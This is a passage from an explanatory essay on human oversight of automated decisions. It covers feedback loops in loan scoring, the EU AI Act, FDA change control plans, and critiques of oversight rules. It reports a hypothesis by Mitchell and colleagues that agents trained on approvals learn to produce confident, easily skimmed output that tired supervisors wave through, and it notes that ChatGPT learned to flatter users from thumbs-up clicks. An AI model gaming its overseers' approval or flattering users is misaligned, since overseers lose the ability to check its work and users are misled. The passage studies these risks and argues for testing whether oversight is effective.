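The clerk's signatures can do further damage if the scoring program is retrained on the week's files, because it would treat 297 refusals as confirmed. Repayment records wouldn't correct the mistake, because applicants who never got a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

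Article 15 of the AI Act addresses such feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after going on the market must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A lender could do this by granting loans to a small random sample of the people its score would refuse. The lender would lose money on those who defaulted, but it would find out where the score is wrong.

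When a manufacturer retrains a medical device on doctors' corrections, the version doctors then use is not the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. To deal with such changes, the FDA lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, in which they state in advance what may change and how they will test the result. The agency issued its final recommendations for these plans in August 2025, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

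A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without filing a new application each time, though some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable.

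A plan for a sepsis program that learns from doctors' overrides might let the program update its estimates of how well each dose works, but not add new drugs or types of patient. Before releasing each update, the manufacturer could test it on records not used in training and cancel it if unsafe recommendations became more common.

Most of the doctors' stops may block safe advice, so a program retrained on these corrections might learn only to recommend what doctors already do. A test of agreement with doctors would then show an improvement even if the program's advice were no better. The plan therefore needs a measure that doesn't come from the same corrections.

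A plan also covers only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw. Doctors' corrections are most valuable when they reveal an unexpected fault, such as a reward that encourages undertreatment, but the manufacturer may need to submit a new application before repairing the fault. This delays the repair but lets the FDA check a change whose effects nobody has planned for.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

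Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise systems that people can't supervise. He pointed to evidence that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and argued that a rule relying on their judgement gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a doubtful system on the grounds that a person will check it, and when the system does harm, that person can be blamed instead of whoever built or bought it. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

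The bank can answer criticism of the score by saying that a person confirms every refusal, but 72 seconds may not be enough for the clerk to find a mistake. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that a competent overseer may not stay competent. An AI agent produces long plans, many actions and a stream of explanations faster than its supervisor can read them. Supervisors get so many requests for approval that they stop reading them closely. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill they need to recognise a bad action. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

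Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could reinforce the decline. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, agents learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People are then less likely to check carefully, which makes their approvals an even less reliable sign of success.

The paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports or other kinds of automation. The medical evidence on lost skill is mixed, since skill dropped among the Polish endoscopists but not clearly among the Norwegian ones. The training loop is also a hypothesis, but it is plausible because ChatGPT had already learned to flatter users from their thumbs-up clicks.

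Mitchell and colleagues suggest making people record their own view before they see the AI's, but this didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds. They also suggest regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, planted errors, and barring people from approving work when they benefit from the approval. These remedies look stronger because they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. The researchers admit that tracking how people review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of good oversight can become a target.

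The critics still want to keep human oversight. Developers can't list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so testing before release will miss some failures. Reviewing the finished output may come too late, so somebody has to be able to step in while the agent is working. Abolishing the rules would also remove the duty to build a stop button and give someone the authority to press it. The intensive care doctors would have stopped most of the unsafe doses. That isn't enough to justify using a dangerous system, but it is far better than having nobody able to stop an unsafe dose.

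Green's objection therefore applies most strongly to treating the presence of an overseer as proof that a system is safe. A regulator could address much of it by requiring evidence that oversight works, such as the share of planted errors that a bank's clerks catch in a normal working week. Article 14 doesn't require such a figure, but it does require that people can oversee the system "effectively". The delay to 2027 and 2028 leaves time to add a test of effectiveness to the unfinished standards.
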